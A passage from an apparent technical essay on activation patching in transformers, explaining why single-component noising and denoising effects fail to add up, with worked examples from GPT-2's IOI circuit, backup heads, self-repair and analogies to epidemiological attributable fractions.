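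3. If we add up these effects over all components, each m(T) appears once for every member of T. Writing |T| for the number of members,

sum of single noising effects = Σ |T| · m(T)

total effect v(N) − v(none) = Σ m(T), over all nonempty sets T.

A joint term that requires k components therefore counts k times in the sum, just as a case whose causal pie has k of the listed exposures counts k times in a total of attributable fractions. The sum exceeds the total effect by Σ (|T| − 1) · m(T).

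An example in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) has terms of three different sizes. Its function is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

If each x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, every term contributes 1 and the total is 5. Noising x₁ or x₂ removes three terms and noising x₃ removes two, so the effects add up to 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, or 160 percent of the total. The identity gives the same result, since three terms count once, one counts twice and one counts three times. The paper calls these full effects, meaning that each includes every term involving the feature. A pure effect includes only the feature's own term, so here the pure effects add up to 3, or 60 percent. The Shapley value is between the two and divides each joint term equally among its members.

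Unlike pies, joint terms can be negative. In the OR network, A and B each have a term of 100 percent, and their joint term is −100 percent because having both is no better than having one. Noising either one therefore has an effect of 100 − 100 = 0. When a network contains both kinds of dependence, a joint term gives only their net effect, as the 6 joint cancers did.

A component's denoising effect generally differs from its pure effect, v(i alone) − v(none). In the residual-stream example, A's pure effect is 2 − 1 = 1, because B stays at its corrupted value. A's denoising effect is 1.5, because B recomputes its output from the restored stream. For B, the pure effect is 0.5 and the denoising effect is 1. The two effects are equal if, in both experiments, the component has its clean value while everything else, including the embeddings (the token vectors at the start of the stream), stays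 at its corrupted value. The AND, OR, sum and cancellation networks in the first table meet this condition, but the chain does not.

### When the effects do add

The effect of noising any group equals the sum of its members' noising effects exactly when every joint term with two or more members is zero. The score is then a constant plus a separate contribution from each component, as in the plain sum and the cancellation network.

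It is much easier for the scores to total 100 percent, because the overcounts and undercounts only have to balance. Chen and colleagues describe a small circuit in which A₁ and A₂ form an AND, A₃ and A₄ form an OR, and the final component adds the two results. If each half supplies 50 percent of the score, the noising effects of the four components are 50, 50, 0 and 0 percent, and the denoising effects are 0, 0, 50 and 50 percent. Both lists total 100 percent, but noising A₃ and A₄ together removes 50 percent of the score, although noising either one alone removes nothing. This circuit has the same structure as the two-person population in which the separate effects of two exposures happened to equal their joint effect.

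Comparing noising with denoising can also miss dependence. Suppose that a behavior needs any two of three components. Removing one from the clean run leaves two, and restoring one in the corrupted run provides only one, so all six single-component effects are zero. Mueller recommends patching in both directions, as do Chen and colleagues. That would find the members of a simple AND or OR, but in this case a researcher has to patch at least two components at once.

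Heimersheim and Nanda nevertheless say that most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space". The residual stream and the final logits are sums of component outputs, apart from a normalization step, so a component that always writes +1 in favor of "Mary" adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components write. They add that this fails when a component's output depends on its input. Their argument is a good reason to expect additivity among components that write directly to the output, but a weak one for early heads, which mainly change what later heads do.

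### Noising equals denoising plus an interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the difference between the noising and denoising effects as a separate quantity. They start with one component, M, and its bypass, which is everything that carries information past M at that point in the network. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the stream that enters the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. For an MLP layer, the bypass is the stream that continues past the layer. Every component has a bypass because each layer adds its result to the stream rather than replacing the stream.

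There are four possible runs, since M and its bypass can each be clean or corrupted. The interaction, which they call INT, is

INT = clean score − noised score − denoised score + corrupted score.

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the same expression, so

noising effect = denoising effect + INT.

This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every component and every pair of prompts. The paper adds an interpretation of the difference. In the noised run, M has its corrupted value and the bypass is clean, while in the denoised run M is clean and the bypass is corrupted. INT therefore measures how much the effect of M depends on whether the bypass is clean or corrupted.

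For the invented head X in the first section, the noising effect is 40 percent of the gap and the denoising effect is 30 percent, so INT is the remaining 10 percent. The paper also splits the whole gap into the denoising effect, the part that the bypass supplies while M is corrupted, and INT. For head X these are 30, 60 and 10 percent. Corrupting the bypass instead of X would have a noising effect of 60 + 10 = 70 percent. The noising effects of X and its bypass therefore add up to 110 percent, because the 10 percent that needs both is counted twice.

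### Distance and curvature

The size of INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves M, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the later computation is. Let Ψ be the function that takes the stream just after M and returns the score. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in M and in the bypass between the corrupted and the clean run. The paper proves that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is an average of the second derivatives of Ψ over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure how a slope changes. Here, they measure how much a change in the bypass alters the effect of a change in M.

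Suppose, for example, that the stream is a single number and the score is its square. The stream is 0 in the corrupted run, and the clean prompt adds 1 through M and 2 through the bypass. The scores are then 9 for the clean run, 4 with M corrupted, 1 with the bypass corrupted and 0 with both corrupted, so INT is 9 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 4. The second derivative of a square is 2 everywhere, and multiplying it by the two contributions, 1 and 2, also gives 4.

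The formula gives an upper bound,

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ in the region),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of a vector and the largest curvature is the greatest second derivative, in absolute value, in any direction. The result applies to standard transformers because their nonlinear operations are smooth. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the patched activations of six heads gradually from clean to corrupted, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula would suggest if the curvature changes little along the way.

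INT is zero if the change of prompt leaves M or its bypass unaffected. It is also zero if the effects of M and the bypass on the score add, as they do whenever Ψ is linear in the region. Very similar prompts make both δ_M and δ_B small, which explains why in 2020 Vig and colleagues found almost equal noising and denoising effects when they changed only a pronoun, from "she" to "he". Choosing similar prompts can therefore reduce INT without improving our understanding of how the model works.

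Compiled networks are a useful check because their algorithms are known in advance. Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer and stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested. Most operations in these programs read a single changing variable, so the effect of patching it adds to the effects of whatever bypasses it. Methods for finding circuits may look more reliable on these networks than they are on trained language models, where this separation is not guaranteed.

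### Groups of components and a change of sign

INT concerns one component and its bypass. For groups, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising all the components in a set equals the sum of their single noising effects plus a correction, xINT, for every subset with two or more members. For a pair this is

xINT(A,B) = effect of noising both − effect of noising A − effect of noising B.

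In the AND network, xINT is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 percent, although INT is +100 for each component. The signs differ because INT is a component's noising effect minus its denoising effect, while xINT is the correction added to a sum of effects to remove double counting. The −6 in the cancer example is the same correction, where the effect of removing both exposures is 9 + 8 − 6 = 11 cases.

| Network | Joint term m(A,B) | INT of A | INT of B | xINT(A,B) |
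|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +100 | +100 | +100 | −100 |
| OR | −100 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| Chain | +100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Plain sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One therefore has to reverse the sign of xINT for a pair before comparing it with the interaction contrast. This reversal does not apply to every group size. If a behavior needs three components, the single effects total 300 percent, each of the three pairs contributes −100 percent, and the group of three contributes +100 percent, for a correct total of 100 percent.

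In a larger network, xINT(A,B) is minus the sum of every joint term that contains both A and B, including those that need further components, because noising starts from a clean run in which all other components are present. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) derives a related result for removing components in sequence. Removing a set of components first changes the effect of a further component by the sum of all the interactions between it and at least one of the removed components. In the AND network, removing B first lowers the effect of A from 100 percent to 0, and in the OR network it raises the effect from 0 to 100 percent. These changes equal xINT in the table.

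In the chain, noising and denoising give the same result, so INT is zero for both components, yet their single effects total 200 percent. A researcher who found equal noising and denoising effects for every head could conclude that each head's effect does not depend on its bypass for that pair of prompts. The researcher would still have to patch two heads in the same run to find out whether their effects add.

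## How large is the gap in real language models?

The clearest measurement of the gap is on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt keeps the sentence template but has unrelated names. They noised whole groups of heads at every token position and let the MLP layers recompute.

| Heads noised | Loss in logits | Percent of the loss from all heads |
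|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 | 129 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 | 39 |
| **Sum of the two separate losses** | **6.19** | **168** |
| **All 144 heads together** | **3.68** | **100** |

The two groups share no heads and together include every head, yet their separate effects add up to 168 percent of the joint effect. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend at most 0.15 logits either way, so sampling error cannot explain the excess. Noising the circuit alone lowers performance more than noising all the heads, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

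This happens because the 118 outside heads help or hurt depending on whether the circuit is intact. Noising them lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, so without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. The circuit contributes 2.24 logits without the other heads, the other heads contribute −1.08 without the circuit, and another 2.52 logits require both groups. Noising either group removes those 2.52 logits, so the sum of 6.19 counts them twice.

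Wang and colleagues found a mean clean score of 3.56. If the clean score on these prompts was similar, noising all the heads leaves the score near zero, where the model gives the two names about equal logits, while noising only the circuit leaves it about one logit below zero, where the model gives the wrong name the higher logit.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had already reported a similar result in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, where they removed edges instead of heads. They studied IOI and the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should choose a number above 73. On both tasks, removing the complete model did less damage than removing the circuit when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they set them to zero. The excess therefore depends on the replacement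 values as well as on the network.

### Patterns by type of head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patched each of the 26 heads on its own. The effects of noising each head alone add up to 5.66 logits, or 119 percent of the 4.75 logits lost when all 26 are noised together. The excess is modest only because five heads have negative effects, which partly cancel the positive ones. The other 21 effects total 8.59 logits, or 181 percent of the joint loss.

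The next table gives the total of the single-head effects for each type of head. Duplicate-token heads detect a repeated name directly. Previous-token and induction heads together detect it indirectly. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. S-inhibition heads then steer attention away from the repeated name.

| Type of head | Number | Sum of noising effects | Sum of denoising effects |
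|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Previous-token | 2 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Induction | 4 | 2.01 | 0.03 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3.67 | 0.56 |
| Name movers | 3 | 0.20 | 4.48 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | −2.08 | −2.46 |
| **All** | **26** | **5.66** | **3.51** |

Noising the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads one at a time lowers the score by a total of 3.42 logits, but restoring them one at a time in the corrupted run recovers nothing. Their clean output helps later heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The corrupted prompt contains neither name, so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, wherever they attend. A name mover's clean output already favors "Mary", so restoring it does raise the score.

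The two negative name movers, which write in favor of the wrong name, have negative effects in both directions. The size of these effects also depends on other heads. Noising one of them, head 7 in layer 10, normally raises the score by 1.25 logits, but raises it by only 0.62 if S-inhibition head 6 in layer 8 is already noised.

Patching two heads in the same run confirms that the early heads and the S-inhibition heads depend on one another. In all 36 pairs of an early head and an S-inhibition head, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The difference is largest for the same S-inhibition head, whose separate effect is 1.21 logits, and an induction head in layer 5, whose separate effect is 1.08. Noising both causes a loss of 1.79 logits rather than 2.30. But in all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover, the joint effect is larger than the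 sum.

These are averages over prompts, and the values for individual prompts can differ widely. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Noising and denoising rank heads differently

Researchers often use patching scores only to rank components, so it matters whether noising and denoising at least rank them in the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare the two orders across all of a model's attention heads. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

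| Task | Model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The year's last two digits become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Unrelated names | 0.15 |
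| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | The year's last two digits become 01 | 0.10 |

Agreement is nearly perfect when the two prompts are very similar but can almost vanish when they differ more. A task on gender bias falls in between, at 0.603. The lowest values need some caution, because most heads in a large model do almost nothing on a given task, and the order of their tiny effects may be largely noise. But the disagreement also involves heads that matter. In GPT-2 small, all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads are among the top 26 by noising, but only one is among the top 26 by denoising.

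A high correlation does not establish additivity either, because noising and denoising also agree in a chain.

The compiled Tracr programs are at the other extreme, with 99 of the 129 showing practically no interaction (INT). In the other 30, INT is zero for nearly half of the component-input pairs where patching changes the output. When INT is zero, noising and denoising give the same scores, so a method that ignores this kind of interaction will rarely lose points for it on a benchmark built on these programs.

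Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast between compiled and trained networks. They tested whether each circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it eliminates the behavior, and whether it is free of unnecessary edges. Both compiled circuits met all three standards. None of the four circuits from trained transformers met all three, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits met none.

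### Joint effects larger than the sum

The joint effect of several components can also be larger than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda measured the effects of neighboring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL as it completed facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the corrupted run, they restored a whole window of layers at once, and they also restored each layer separately and added up the effects. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum.

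Those figures come from one set-up, with random noise as the corruption and probability as the score. Across the other combinations of corruption, score and window size, the joint peak was typically still at least 20 percent higher. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. Restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, and the layers may together perform a computation that no single layer can. The second reason describes an AND structure, where the effects of denoising single layers are too small to add up to the joint effect.

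In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the same direction in newer models, OLMo-2 at 1 and 7 billion parameters, both before and after training to follow instructions. Each prompt had an instruction, such as to state whether an animal can fly, and a query. They replaced the instruction with a filler token and overwrote the filler's residual stream with the one the model had computed at the end of the instruction. Overwriting it at two layers together restored more of the right answer than the two single-layer effects combined, in all models and on all eight tasks. However, these layers hold successive states of one stream, so the result is weaker evidence about separate heads or MLP layers.

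Noising can also produce a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects when components substitute for each other. In the Greater-Than circuit of GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of early MLP layers with their averages over the corrupted prompts. Replacing the second layer's output reduced performance by 0.374 logits, replacing the third's reduced it by 0.517, and replacing both reduced it by 1.107. The separate effects add up to about 80 percent of the joint effect. Of the six pairs among the first four MLP layers, two show this pattern, and in the other four the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

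### One group of heads with two totals

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows that the same heads can produce both kinds of gap. The task is to predict a block of 128 random tokens that appears twice in a row. The first time, GPT-2 small has no way to predict the tokens, and its average prediction error is 12.61 nats (a unit of log probability). The second time, it can copy them from the first block, and the error drops to 0.21 nats. Wang used the model's weights to find 30 heads that appear to read one another's outputs, mean-ablated subsets of them, and measured how much of this 12.40-nat improvement disappeared.

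The group of 30 heads includes the five main induction heads. Removing those five destroyed 60.8 percent of the improvement, removing the other 25 destroyed 72.9 percent, and removing all 30 destroyed 94.7 percent. The two parts' separate effects add up to 141 percent of the whole group's effect. But Wang also divided the 25 heads into one previous-token head, whose removal destroyed 1.9 percent, and the remaining 24, whose removal destroyed 13.5 percent. The three parts' effects add up to only 76.2 percent of the improvement, or 80 percent of the group's effect.

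Both totals are correct. Removing the previous-token head and the 24 others separately destroys 15.4 percent in total, while removing them together destroys 72.9 percent, so they largely substitute for each other. The induction heads and the other 25 mostly depend on each other, so their separate effects overlap.

Wang repeated the two-part division in larger models, including two from Pythia, a family of open models. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of the improvement from copying.

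| Model | Main induction heads in the group | Rest of the group | Sum | Whole group | Sum as a percentage of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 133.7 | 94.7 | 141 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 93.4 | 86 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.0 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 108.5 | 95 |
| Pythia-160m | 18.5 | 92.1 | 110.6 | 86.2 | 128 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.7 | 96.9 | 132.6 | 97.1 | 137 |

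A value above 100 in the first four columns of figures can mean that the model predicted the second block worse than the first. In Pythia-160m, removing the whole group did less damage than removing most of it, as with the heads of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The total for GPT-2 large is close to 100 percent mainly because its induction heads have almost no effect on their own. The groups in the larger models are also very coarse. In Pythia-2.8B, the group has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and in GPT-2 large, removing random sets of heads the same size as its group destroyed more than 20 percent of the improvement. In a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing random sets destroyed up to 97.1 percent, so Wang does not count that model's results as evidence.

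### How much rests on GPT-2

The 168 percent result and the patterns by type of head come from one model with 124 million parameters, one task and one kind of corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the IOI circuit because earlier researchers had mapped it by removing groups of heads, and had found backup heads in the process. We would therefore expect strong interactions in this circuit. It also divides unusually cleanly into heads with distinct functions, and circuits for other tasks or in other models may not.

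There are fewer direct comparisons of sums with joint effects for larger models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The score fell 0.97 logits less than the sum of these heads' direct contributions to the output. About half of the difference came from changes in the output of other heads and MLP layers. However, this sum adds up direct contributions, not the effects of patching each head.

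*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) made a closer comparison in several medical language models. It measured the effects of removing a set of attention heads and a set of MLP neurons, separately and then together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 24 percent below the sum of the separate effects, so the sum was 131 percent of the joint effect. The paper interprets this as redundancy between heads and neurons. But if either set could replace the other, removing both should do more damage than the sum, as in the OR network. A smaller joint effect fits better with sets that depend on each other or with heads that feed the neurons. The differences in the other models were small, and the paper leaves them uninterpreted until they are replicated.

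### Where additivity nearly holds

Single neurons may come closer to additivity than heads or whole layers. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) removed pairs of important neurons from different layers, 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, and averaged over 16 prompts. The largest interactions were between late layers, but they did not provide a consistent correction, since their sum on each prompt had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the deficit in the single-neuron effects. The paper therefore keeps the additive ranking as a first approximation. However, the low correlation does not establish that the interactions are small, because large interactions with varying signs could also produce it.

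Another test is to fit one additive score per component and use the scores to predict what happens when many components are removed at once. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) did this for ResNet50, an image classifier. With random sets of 5 percent of the components removed, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.34 for the best competing method. That corresponds to about 42 percent of the variance for the additive scores, and their predictions became less accurate as more components were removed.

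For ranking heads, additive scores can work much better than these gaps suggest. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns which heads matter by patching them in sets, and tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Learning from sets gave better rankings than learning from single heads in all three models, but simply ranking heads by the effect of noising each one alone was almost as good. In one test, they noised the top-ranked heads together and compared the loss with the loss from noising all the heads, giving extra weight to small groups. The new method averaged 0.65 with one fixed setting per model and 0.67 with settings tuned to each task, while the simple ranking averaged 0.64. A ranking can be good even if the effects don't add up, as long as interactions rarely move an important head far down the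 list.

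## Can a component do the work although removing it changes little?

The effects of removing causes one at a time can add up to less than the whole effect when a second cause acts in the absence of the first. Removing the first cause then changes little, so its score is near zero even if it produced the outcome. Epidemiologists faced this problem when courts had to decide whose illness an exposure had caused.

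### Excess cases and etiologic cases

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, pointed out that "attributable to an exposure" has two meanings. An excess case would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one that the exposure helped to cause, even if the person would have fallen ill a little later for another reason. Every excess case is also etiologic, but the formula for the attributable fraction counts only excess cases.

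Their most extreme example is a First World War soldier killed by a machine-gun bullet ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, so he is an etiologic case of machine-gun fire. If the shell would have killed him by the end of the day anyway, he is not an excess case. Removing the shell would not have saved him either. The excess fractions of bullet and shell for this death therefore add up to 0 percent, even though we know the bullet killed him.

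The two fractions can also differ widely in realistic data. Suppose that 24 veterans of a nuclear weapons test develop leukemia within 20 years, and that 18 of them would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 25 percent. The etiologic fraction depends on what the radiation did:

- If it caused mutations that led to leukemia in six people and did nothing to the others, the etiologic fraction is also 25 percent.
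- If it brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24 cases, and the etiologic fraction is 100 percent. Only six cases are in excess because the other 18 would still have fallen within the 20 years.

Both accounts predict 24 cases with radiation and 18 without, so a larger study of the same kind could not show which is right. The difference matters for a rule proposed in the US at the time, which would pay full compensation only if the exposure had probably caused the illness. The probability that radiation caused a veteran's illness would be 25 percent on one account and 100 percent on the other. A planner who wants to know how many cases a ban would prevent within 20 years needs only the excess fraction.

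### Two completed pies

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, restate the distinction in terms of causal pies. One person can complete two pies. If one pie is complete first, it causes the disease and preempts the other. If both become complete at the same moment, for example because they share the component that arrives last, the disease is overdetermined.

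In their invented example, one pie for liver cancer contains a gene deletion and aflatoxin (a mold toxin), and another contains hepatitis C and alcohol. Of 100 people with the deletion, five develop the cancer within 12 years. Of 100 otherwise identical people without it, three do. The excess fraction is therefore 2/5, or 40 percent. But in three of the five cases, the pie with the deletion was completed first. One of these three people later acquired hepatitis C and alcohol, and would have had cancer by year 12 even without the deletion. All three cases count toward the etiologic fraction, which is therefore 60 percent.

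Such overlap is more common when pies share components. Suppose one pie needs one further component and the other needs two, and each component occurs independently in 40 percent of people. If the pies share no further components, 6.4 percent of exposed people complete both. If they share one, two components are enough to complete both pies, and the figure rises to 16 percent.

Researchers can't find the missing etiologic case in people, because they would have to compare each patient with a perfect counterpart at the moment the disease began, then drop the counterpart from the study before the second causal pie could act. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same model twice on the same prompt, once with a change, and prevent any part of the model from reacting to that change.

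### Suzy's rock arrives first

Philosophers illustrate preemption with a variant of the rock-throwing story in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives. If she had not thrown, his rock would have broken it a moment later, so by the usual test her throw made no difference.

Mueller argues that tests which alter one component at a time systematically miss such causes. He considers preemption the easier case, because a researcher can remove the components already found and look for new ones that now matter. In his account, the first round finds the primary cause and misses only the backup. This is true if the backup replaces only part of what the primary cause did. If it replaces everything, as Billy's rock does, the first round finds neither. Overdetermination is harder because no single removal reveals a cause to start from, so the researcher may have to search over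 sets of components.

Mueller argues that missing even a few components matters, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the missing components would not be a random sample. Components have effects of all sizes, so removing even a partly redundant one should have some effect. But researchers usually keep only the components whose scores pass some threshold, and redundancy can push an important component below it.

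### How the backup heads came to light

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the model still mostly solved the IOI task. They then looked for heads that now wrote the right name to the output. They found eight that passed their 2 percent threshold and called them backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a later measurement in which removing the three name movers changed the score by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The paper also proves that measuring single components in an intact model can give identical results for a dormant backup and a component that does nothing. Its method ranks heads by how much their effects grow after the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen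 other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that uses only the intact model. But the researcher has to know the primary heads in advance. When the name movers were replaced with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40 percent, no better than chance.

The clearest case of a hidden primary component is head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9), one of the name movers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, restoring this head in the corrupted run recovers 2.575 logits, more than any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run removes only 0.294 logits, which ranks twelfth. The head can evidently supply most of the right answer, yet the model performs almost as well without it.

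The same paper found that the backups taking over is only part of the explanation. It measured each head's noising effect with the name movers intact and again after removing them.

| Head | Role | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

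Four of the eight backups behave most like name movers, and three of those four have about the same effect with and without the name movers, so they were already contributing before the name movers were removed. L10H7 changes the most in the table. It hurts performance when the name movers are present and helps slightly when they are absent. Much of what looks like replacement may therefore be the loss of a harmful effect.

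### Self-repair in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let later layers recompute.

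They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should also harm the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. They then measured what every later layer wrote after each removal. In their examples, one later attention layer wrote more of the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the top answer, pushed it down less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logits. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

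*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text, using several model families and up to a million tokens. It defined self-repair as the drop in the next token's logit expected from the head's direct effect, minus the actual drop. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the next token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

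For many heads in later layers, removal led to some repair on average, but the repair was rarely complete. Its size varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the prediction improved when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain this, and identified two that contribute.

The first is normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream larger, so removing the head usually shrinks the divisor and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to multiply the remaining logits by 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31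 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. By a rough estimate, normalization made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

The second mechanism is a small number of "erasure" neurons, which partly cancel what an earlier head writes. When the head is removed, they cancel less, which offsets part of the loss. In Llama-7B, a single neuron repaired at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases where that effect was largest. Different prompts involve different neurons.

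Rushing and Nanda also speculate that repair occurs because the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects whatever error remains. If one head fails to do a job, the next head that can do it can still detect that it is needed. This would fit the behavior of backup name movers, which copy names on ordinary text and start doing so on the IOI task if they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. But induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have such substitutes, which counts against the idea.

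### Does anything switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most of this compensation is present before anyone removes a component. Removing a component gives only two measurements, before and after, which cannot distinguish a part that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change. The researchers therefore changed the component gradually.

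Their task was to judge statements true or false, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried between 53 and 57 percent of the verdict. For every true statement they had a false twin, and they moved the core neurons step by step from their value on one twin to their value on the other. A quantity λ describes the position: 1 is the clean value, 0 the midpoint and −1 the opposite twin's value. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. A dormant backup should contribute nothing until the signal is weak enough, and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line,

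contribution = own + γ · λ,

where "own" is a constant and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the component works against the core neurons in the clean run, and its opposition shrinks as their signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two further values fairly well.

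In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads. Seven followed such a line, and all seven opposed the signal, which agrees with the behavior of L10H7. This does not settle the question for the other three heads. The share of components that oppose the signal may also be lower elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components for writing words for "true" or "false". They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked for it. This lower figure may partly reflect the score they used, since normalization multiplies all logits by the same factor and so adds less to a small difference between two logits than to one large logit.

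### Holding the backup still

McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produced it or the layers that would have compensated. They suggested looking to the theory of actual causality, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and others developed for cases like Suzy's. In this theory, we can remove the supposed cause while holding some other facts, called witnesses, as they actually were. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same test does not make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether he throws or not.

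In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this to patching. Let M be the components under test and W the witnesses, a set of components downstream of M. The witnessed noising effect is

clean score − score on the clean prompt with M corrupted and W held at its clean values.

Researchers rarely know which witnesses to hold fixed, so they average this effect over many randomly chosen sets M and W. This average is called the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE.

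On the IOI task, ordinary noising gave the name movers a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The order now matches the account of Wang and colleagues, in which the name movers do most of the copying. But the backups' score fell only a little, so they also contributed in the clean run, unlike Billy's rock.

### Searching over sets

Random sampling takes too many runs in a large model, so the paper's ranking method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of attention heads are worth testing.

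1. Give every head a number that controls how likely the method is to select it. All numbers start at zero.
2. Add random noise to the numbers and select the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to obtain several sets.
3. If the setting calls for witnesses, choose them at random from the heads downstream of each set.
4. Corrupt each set in the clean run, hold its witnesses at their clean values, and record the loss in score.
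5. Use the gradient of the average loss to adjust the numbers, so that harmful sets become more likely in the next draw.
6. Reduce k in stages, for example from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small. Large sets can catch a component together with its backup, and small ones help to separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be in the same set.
7. Rank the heads by the adjustments that the gradients called for over the whole run, after limiting the influence of any single step.

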